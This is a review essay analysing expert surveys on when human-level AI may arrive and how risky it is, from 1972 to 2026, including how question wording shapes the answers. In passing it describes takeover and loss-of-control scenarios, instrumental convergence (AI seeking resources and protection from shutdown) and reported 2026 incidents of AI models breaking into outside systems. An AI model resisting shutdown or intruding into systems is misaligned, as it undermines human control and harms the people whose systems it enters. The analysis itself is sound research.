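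AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the survey's only question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The question followed a definition quoted from Bostrom's book, which describes superintelligence as any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
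| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added up the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of their comments. One was "Centuries most likely. But not never," which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* also quotes. In another, a fellow called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

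That last comment points to a weakness in the question. Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid words associated with one side of the argument, but Etzioni named Bostrom and his book in the first sentence of his question. Some fellows' answers may have reflected their opinion of Bostrom as much as their estimate of a date.

### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them, and their respondents on average put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and he was worried. The two argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore catastrophic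 risks from climate change if most of the harm is more than 25 years away.

They also denied that Bostrom's case depended on early dates. He had written in his book that the survey medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates", so he too thought the estimates of the experts he had polled were too early.

Neither man was neutral. Russell had answered both polls, and Dafoe was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), as the institute noted when it announced the article. But their central criticism is correct, because Etzioni asked when something would happen, and the answers cannot show whether people think it dangerous.

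They were less careful in suggesting that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". A fellow who thought superintelligence was likely but not inevitable had no better option than "more than 25 years".

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, but maintained that his article had contributed unique data to a debate that needed it. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about urgency. In an interview with Carmichael (2016) for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more.

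### Do the two polls conflict?

Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with the earlier survey. One way to test this is to work out how someone with the median views of 2012–13 would have answered Etzioni's survey.

A respondent whose answers matched the pooled medians would see a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and a 10% chance that superintelligence follows within two years and 75% within 30. The calculation here assumes that each chance builds up evenly between the stated points, starting from zero in 2013 for HLMI. Etzioni's 25 years end in 2041. If HLMI came in 2031, superintelligence would have ten years to follow, which gives it a chance of about 29%. Repeating this for every possible year of HLMI, weighting each result by the chance of HLMI in that year and adding them up gives a 17% chance of superintelligence by 2041. The chance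 does not reach 50% until the late 2060s.

The medians of the most cited authors, who most resemble the AAAI fellows, imply a chance of only about 8% by 2041. Someone with either set of medians would have ticked "more than 25 years", as two-thirds of the fellows did. The polls asked about different machines, and given that difference, Etzioni's result is what one would expect from the earlier survey.

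This agreement is easy to achieve, though, because people who expected superintelligence in 2045 and people who expected it in 2700 would have chosen the same answer. Etzioni's results are therefore equally consistent with far later dates than Müller and Bostrom found. Walsh thought the two sets of results looked similar if one matched Etzioni's question to the 90% mark for HLMI, but he warned that the ambiguous question and broad answer ranges made it very difficult to conclude much.

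A real difference between the fellows and the earlier respondents is most likely in the "never" answers. A quarter of the fellows chose "never", compared with 4.1% of the earlier respondents at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark. But the fellows were asked about a machine much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and the earlier respondents about HLMI, which only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person. Someone could think HLMI possible but not superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked only whether superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of HLMI, not whether it would ever arrive, and they did not publish the "never" answers by group. The published results therefore cannot show whether the most cited authors of 2013 were less sceptical than the fellows of 2016.

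## Repeated surveys of published AI researchers since 2016

In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts tried a new way of choosing respondents. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rather than polling a conference audience or people they knew. Organisers who work from a list of authors can calculate a response rate, look up the people who did not reply, and put the same questions to the conferences' latest authors a few years later.

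Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019, but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions.

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 45 years |
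| 2019 | All 2,652 authors at the 2018 conferences | 524 | 20% | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the 2021 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years |

In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors because another survey team was contacting the other half. For the 2023 survey, it added three conferences and a journal, and tried to reach everyone who had published in any of the six venues in 2022. It found email addresses for 92% of them.

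Far fewer people answered the HLMI question than took the surveys. The 2019 estimate of the date was based on 289 usable answers, partly because many respondents had skipped the forecasting questions. The AI Impacts surveys ask each person a random selection of questions, so the 2023 estimate was based on 1,714 answers.

The 2016 survey's date of 2061 was about twenty years later than the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom had found three years earlier, but this does not necessarily mean researchers had become more pessimistic. AI Impacts asked about a machine that could do every task, not just most professions, and it gave half its respondents a form of the question that produces later dates. Who was asked probably mattered too, since the conference authors Walsh polled in 2017 also gave 2061, even with Müller and Bostrom's easier definition.

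The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, though the last column of the table can give the impression that it did. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which first reported that year's date as 2059, described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The first large change in the expected date came in 2023.

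### From three answers to one date

To fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, the analysts of all four surveys used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine its form, the shape k and the scale θ, and the chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. With only two numbers to adjust and three answers to match, the curve usually misses some of the answers slightly.

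AI Impacts then averages the curves. Suppose three people give a 50% chance within 10, 30 and 200 years, and each of their curves has a shape of 1, the simplest case. The average curve reaches 50% after about 31 years, which is close to the middle answer and far below the mean of the three, 80 years. If the third person had answered "never" instead, the average curve would reach 50% after about 37 years.

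Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale of everyone's curves, and drew a single curve from those two numbers. In the example, that gives 30 years whether the third person says 200 or "never". They cited evidence that this method produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. When they applied it to the answers from 2016, the 50% date moved from 2061 to 2058. The choice of method therefore matters much less than the wording of the questions, at least for that date. It matters more for the 10% and 90% dates, because the median method gives a steeper curve.

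Neither method deals well with doubt about whether the event will happen at all. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist. Zhang and colleagues warn readers to remember this when looking at the distant end of their curves. When respondents wrote "never" in 2023, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years, and found that the exact number made no difference. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis of the AI Impacts data, Adamczewski stresses that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

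Some respondents also found the questions confusing. In 2023 about 200 people said a machine was less likely to have been invented by a later date than by an earlier one, which cannot be true. The team removed those answers.

### Every task or every occupation

All three AI Impacts surveys produced a large gap between the dates for every task (HLMI) and for every occupation (full automation of labour):

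| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys also gives 2136 for the 2016 full automation date.)

The organisers randomly assigned the questions, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering each one. Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may be purely a framing effect, that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they are, or that other differences between the questions mattered.

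One such difference is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. This can't explain much of the gap, because the gap is already large in the near future. If the chance of HLMI rises evenly from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it is about 30% by 2037, while respondents gave full automation only a 10% chance by then. For disruption alone to account for this, respondents would have to believe that a disaster within just 14 years would prevent HLMI in two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by 2037.

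People may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks. A hospital might want a human surgeon because patients trust one, or because the law requires someone to be responsible. Both questions were written to exclude such reasons, with instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may not have followed these instructions, but the survey can't show how many.

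The order of the questions is a better explanation. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four particular jobs, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it too. They had therefore been thinking about the hardest case they could imagine before they reached the question about full automation. The people asked about "every task" had no such preparation and may have pictured ordinary tasks.

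Other results from 2023 fit this explanation. The combined forecasts put HLMI earlier than the automation of surgeons or AI researchers, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could do both jobs. They also put HLMI earlier than solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That question was about a task, so the word "occupation" can't be the whole cause. Respondents apparently gave later dates whenever the organisers named something difficult.

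If this is right, 2047 is probably earlier than the date the same people would have given after thinking about hard cases. But 2116 isn't necessarily the better estimate, since thinking about the single hardest job could lead people to give a date that is too late.

Grace and colleagues tried a third approach. They asked respondents how far their own research area had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. Half of the projections reached human level within 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date, because HLMI and full automation both depend on the slowest areas, while the median projection describes a typical area. The projections are also much more optimistic than the answers Hanson got when he asked about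 ten experts a similar question around 2012.

Many people quote only the HLMI date. AI Impacts cautioned in 2022 that this date was probably earlier than an overall estimate from the survey would be, because it left out the answers about full automation.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for HLMI was 17 years later when the organisers gave respondents years and asked for probabilities than when they gave probabilities and asked for years. That difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a survey that used only one form of the question could not be compared with a survey that used only the other. The AI Impacts surveys can be compared with each other because they all used a mix of both forms.

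The effect may depend on the subject. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers asked AI experts and the public in 2024 when AI systems would have subjective experience, again using both forms of the question, and found no significant difference between them. With fixed years, the experts' median chance was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. With fixed probabilities, their median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The fixed-year answers imply a slightly higher chance in the near future and a lower chance by the end of the century. Nobody has explained why the form of the question matters so much more for HLMI.

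### Did opinion change, or only the sample?

Each survey reached mostly different people, so a change in the forecast dates might only reflect who replied. The most direct test is to ask the same people again. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, using the original definition of HLMI. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the person's earlier answers. The group's date for an even chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

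Over three years, the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Still, one would expect the wait to have shrunk if researchers had been steadily shortening their timelines as AI improved.

The new 2019 sample is harder to interpret. It gave a date of 2060, close to the 2058 that the same method gave for 2016, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of stable opinion. But they had asked about a less capable machine, which needed to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and did not have to do them more cheaply. If respondents took account of this definition, the similar date means that opinion had become somewhat more pessimistic, as it had among the 49 people. If they reacted only to the general idea of human-level AI, opinion had not moved.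 Because the definitions differ, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own surveys.

Between 2016 and 2019, the forecasts for 13 of 18 specific achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel, moved earlier. In the new 2019 sample, respondents' dates for these achievements did not correlate significantly with their dates for HLMI.

#### The change between 2022 and 2023

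The 13-year change after 2022 is much better established. The organisers had added four venues, so Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers who had published there held different views from those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The two groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation, a small part of the 48-year change in the full automation date.

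The respondents' backgrounds can't explain the change either. The largest known difference is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had been in this group, the date would have moved by only about 11 years. Neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on the dates.

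The statistical test supports this. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities form, the average wait for an even chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (confidence interval about 8 to 17 years), after the analysts excluded the most extreme answers. People who were given fixed years answered with later dates, but even that half of the 2023 respondents expected a slightly shorter wait (34 years) than the whole 2022 group (37 years).

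Opinion among published researchers almost certainly shifted between the two surveys, which were 14 months apart. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between. The comparison is between two groups of respondents, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote again to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, but its report gives no results for them.

For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% dates moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the full automation date had moved 26 years in the other direction. Part of this instability comes from small samples, since only 97 people received the full automation question in 2016 and 202 answers counted in 2022. But because the task forecasts barely changed, researchers are probably not basing their full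 automation dates on them.

### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not reply, which could in principle cause a large error. If the nonrespondents gave HLMI an average chance of 35% by 2047, the figure for everyone invited would be about 37%, not 50%.

The organisers looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see whether the majority who did not respond differed from those who did. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

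Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with when people expected HLMI. The main exception was education in Asia. If one treats people living in Asia and people educated there as the same group, correcting for their lower response rate would move the HLMI date earlier by less than a year.

This check covers only publicly available information. Two people with the same job, country and number of citations may differ in whether they consider forecasting worthwhile, and that could affect both the dates they predict and their willingness to reply. The organisers tried to reduce this risk by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, a payment that had substantially raised the response rate in a trial before they offered it to everyone. Those who answered were a far more ordinary group of researchers than the AGI enthusiasts of the earlier polls, and only 7.6% of them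 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

#### Criticisms and replies

Grace answered the survey's critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology. Much of the FAQ defends the answers about human extinction, but several points also apply to the predicted dates.

Some critics thought that many respondents had skipped questions. Grace replied that the organisers had deliberately shown most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022.

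Grace answered complaints about the low response rate by citing an analysis of 199 online surveys. The median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people got around 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues polled more AI researchers and got 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers did their job well, but not that the people who replied were typical.

Critics also suspected that people already committed to AI safety were more likely to take part. AI Impacts agrees this is likely, but only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In 2022 the organisers tried invitations with different logos, including those of institutes known for work on AI risk, and saw no clear effect on the response rate.

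There is less evidence about people who refuse because they disapprove, as Hubert Dreyfus did with Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. In 2024 the organisers added a link that let people quickly explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, 12 used it, and two of them said that one of their reasons was that they objected to the consequences of such research. Grace thinks such refusals are too rare to matter much, but 12 volunteers can't establish how rare they are.

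The most basic criticism is that AI researchers have no valid way of predicting these dates. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, and the first weakness she lists is that the answers vary with the form of the question. She defends the survey by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't support any particular date, and Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

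### The newest figures

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Researchers have continued to rely on the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues, for example, cited its date of 2047 in their April 2026 review.

The closest thing to a newer survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same group of experts in successive waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected AGI by 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the panel's definition of AGI as a system that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

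The dates 2047 and 2050 come from different questions, so they do not show that experts have moved their forecast later. AGI under the LEAP definition can cost more than a human worker and need not do physical work, so it should arrive before HLMI. The institute also asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that colleagues will argue about it for ten years should answer 2050. The condition that the panel agrees before 2100 makes the date earlier, because it leaves out the possibility that the panel will not agree this century.

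In 2025, a critic quoted on a forum page about *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that the institute had reported answers to a question about other panelists as if they were ordinary probabilities. The institute then changed its report to give the share of panelists whom the average expert expected to choose a particular description of AI progress.

LEAP provides a recent comparison of the same people's answers, which the AI Impacts surveys lack. Among experts who took part in both the first and the eighth wave, the share who thought AI would most likely turn out to be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Unlike the 49 researchers of 2019, these experts came to expect more from AI, although the question was about its impact rather than a date.

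Self-selected groups and people who work at the leading AI companies expect faster progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus uses yet another definition of AGI, which includes some skill in robotics. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, a small team of forecasters, predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Such a system might still be unable to do many other jobs.

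In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that 91% of its staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The 2023 survey of published researchers underrepresented people in industry, which may have made its predicted dates too late for the field as a whole. However, that survey found few significant links between respondents' backgrounds and their predicted dates, and Anthropic's staff may be as unusual within industry as AGI enthusiasts once were among academics.

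## What experts have said about risk, from 1972 to 2026

Pollsters have asked AI experts about danger since the first poll in 1972, when they asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Michie reported that about half of those who answered the question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Nearly as many saw a serious risk as dismissed it, although many computer scientists in the poll thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

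These words can't be converted into percentages, because a person who saw a 5% chance of a takeover might have called it negligible because it was unlikely, or substantial because so much was at stake. Michie's article also doesn't define "takeover". Some respondents may have imagined computers that ran a city competently and had become indispensable, which would be a loss of control but not necessarily a disaster.

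The AI@50 audience may have voted on something similar. None of the three questions that Müller and Bostrom printed is about risk, but the other 36 remain unpublished.

### Hope and fear in the same answer

Sandberg and Bostrom report that participants in the 2009 study at AGI-09 disagreed widely about the risk to humanity. In their own poll at the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference, they asked participants how likely five "ultimate consequences" of creating a machine at or beyond human level were, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Participants gave the highest probabilities to the two extremes.

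Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave high probabilities to both extremes, so the group was not simply divided into optimists and pessimists. These people expected the machines to change a great deal but did not know whether for better or worse. Respondents who gave later dates for a 10% chance of such a machine were more likely to predict neutral consequences. The correlation was strong (0.8), though in a group of 35 a few people can produce a strong correlation.

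Published researchers also expressed both hope and fear in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

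### The 31% figure of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom offered the same five outcomes to their four groups. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and choose probabilities that added up to 100%. These are the mean answers:

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
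| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All answers | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The last two figures in the bottom row add up to 31%, the number Dafoe and Russell cited against Etzioni. The paper's abstract rounds it up to "about one in three" and presents it as the chance that the move to superintelligence turns out badly, although the question was about HLMI.

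The groups hardly differed on moderately bad outcomes, but they did on catastrophe. Participants in the two sets of conferences put its probability at 18% and 24%, while the Greek association put it at 6% and the most cited authors at 8%. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a split between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That doesn't fit their own statement that the vast majority of the AGI participants, the most worried group, did technical work.

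Another difference between the groups could explain the gap at least as well. The two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, while the other two had not been selected in this way. People who travel to a conference about the theory or impact of general AI have probably thought more about catastrophe than other researchers, and may also have gone because they were already worried about it. The AGI group's 72 answers raised the overall mean for "extremely bad", which would have been 14% if the four groups had counted equally.

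### Published researchers, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts adopted the five outcomes for its surveys of conference authors, again telling respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, and gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 and 2023 it also asked some respondents directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without telling them to assume anything about HLMI. The table puts these results beside the earlier ones:

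| Year | Danger in the question | Assumes the machine exists? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Takeover of human affairs | No | About half "negligible", most others "substantial" |
| 2011 | Extremely bad consequences | Yes | High weight on both extremes |
| 2012–13 | Extremely bad outcome | Yes | Mean 18% |
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | Yes | Median 5% |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | Yes | Median 5%, mean 14% |
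| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | Yes | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | No | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | No | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | No | Median 10%, mean 19% |

Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

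In the table, the figure for an extremely bad outcome drops from 18% to 5% after 2013, but this does not necessarily mean that experts became much less worried. The 18% is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 5% is a median. The 18% also came from a 2012–13 sample in which AGI enthusiasts were overrepresented.

A fairer comparison uses only means, only the question with five outcomes, and only respondents chosen for their published work. On that basis, the mean was 8% among the most cited authors in 2013, and 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023 among conference authors. These figures show no clear trend, though the 8% is imprecise because only 29 of the most cited authors answered. The median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier in 2023, so researchers evidently did not expect a worse outcome because HLMI would arrive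 sooner.

The fall in the mean from 14% to 9% is harder to interpret. The half of respondents at or below the median of 5% can account for at most 2.5 points of it, so at least half of the fall must have come from the more worried half. Perhaps fewer people with very high estimates took part in the larger survey, or some became less pessimistic. We can't tell from the two averages which explanation is right.

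#### Answers that don't fit together

The last four rows of the table contain two contradictions. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Others include deliberate misuse, such as someone using AI to design a weapon. The chance of extinction from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the chance of extinction from AI in general, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents are an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably gave respondents a definite story to imagine, and people tend to find a definite story more likely than a vague one.

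The second contradiction is that in 2023 the mean answer rose from 9% to 16% when the question did not assume that HLMI would exist. Removing that assumption should usually lower the answer. If someone sees a 90% chance that HLMI will ever exist and a 9% chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance is about 8%, unless less capable AI could also cause the catastrophe.

The most likely reason is the layout of the question. Respondents to the first version had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them good or neutral, so a high figure for catastrophe left less for the others. Respondents to the second version saw only the catastrophic outcome. Five options can also push an estimate up, because a person with no opinion might put 20% on each, giving the two bad outcomes a total of 40%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave those two outcomes 31%.

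Assumptions matter just as much when respondents do take them into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts said that if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Quoting the 25% without the condition would present a warning about one scenario as a general forecast.

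#### Percentages and odds

A study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 found the largest known framing effect on estimates of extinction. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, which is 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

The respondents were members of the public, not AI experts, so the study can't show that researchers would be as easily swayed. It also asked about extinction from any cause. But AI researchers have no data on human extinction either, and the surveys in the table asked them only for words or percentages.

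Very small chances are hard to express as percentages. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted only whole numbers, so a respondent who believed the risk was one in a million had to enter either zero or 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Many people may write "5%" when they mean only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and others may write "1 in 15 million" to mean the same thing. If so, the steady median of 5% in the AI Impacts surveys could partly reflect rounding. Rounding less easily explains the large share of researchers who gave 10% or more, since they could have entered smaller numbers.

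#### Objections to the question itself

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another criticism of the 2023 survey, that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected, among other things, to being told to assume that HLMI would be built. Hubert Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire on similar grounds.

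About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so refusals like Dietterich's can't have changed the result much if they came from people who had already started. A reader commenting on an AI Impacts report suggested that researchers who see little danger may never have opened the survey. The organisers kept the invitation vague to prevent this, which probably helped, but some people would have recognised them from earlier years.

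The criticism that the question promotes an idea is stronger. Someone who has never considered extinction from AI has to come up with a number on the spot, and any number above zero then counts as an expert's estimate of the risk. Asking people what worries them, without suggesting an answer, is one way to find out how much the question influences their responses.

### What researchers mention without a prompt

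*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. One open question was "What worries you most about AI?" The team tried automated methods of sorting the thousands of answers but ended up coding them by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% mentioned existential risk.

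This result is compatible with the 2023 survey, even though at least 38% of respondents to that survey gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. A researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry most about fake videos, which are already common. The 2023 respondents had similar priorities. According to The Decoder, disinformation and deepfakes were among the dangers that concerned them most, and more than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

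The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is misleading, because the 3% are those who put existential risk first, not all those who worry about it. Answers to the open-ended question are good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main concern, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

The UCL researchers also asked respondents to weigh AI's benefits against its risks overall. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. As in 2011 and 2023, people who see more benefits than risks may still think there is a serious risk. The UCL survey had a larger sample than the AI Impacts survey, but its response rate was very low, so the larger sample doesn't make it more representative.

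#### Concern and familiarity

Part of the disagreement may come from how much researchers have read about the subject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who had experience in machine learning or had written a peer-reviewed paper. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 10% replied, and 78% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off.

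Intelligibberish concludes that most researchers are unworried because they haven't studied the question. That may be true of some, and Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. But the cause could run the other way, since people who find the idea implausible have little reason to read about it. The 21% is also a rough figure, because there were only about 110 respondents and they had chosen to answer a survey about AI safety. It does show that AI experts don't necessarily know the arguments about AI risk well.

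### Should development slow down?

Researchers agree more about the need to prioritize research on AI risks than about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted research on reducing the risks of AI to have a higher priority. They also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed than the current one (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose a faster one.

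The UCL survey gave a different impression a year later. Four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour. But those opposed could have included people who were content with the pace of 2024 and did not want to slow down.

The newest figure is higher. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a Digital Journal article published on 7 November, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Sandle takes the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

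A rise from 35% to more than half in three years would be a large change, and a plausible one after so much rapid progress, but the headline share cannot establish it without details of the sample and the exact question. A majority among randomly chosen conference authors would support Sandle's reading, while a majority among people recruited through AI safety networks would show only agreement among campaigners. The figure also combines people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want the work to end. The earlier question was about AI progress in general, so a researcher could have favoured faster progress in medical AI then and slower progress at the frontier now without changing their mind.

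Surveys of other professions don't fill the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security practitioners in its 2026 survey thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or exceeded their own threshold for pressing on with US leadership in AI. Each person set a different threshold, so the 61% doesn't measure how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was. The survey also closed before that year's incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems.

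### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI systems that automate AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that the abilities of such systems will grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

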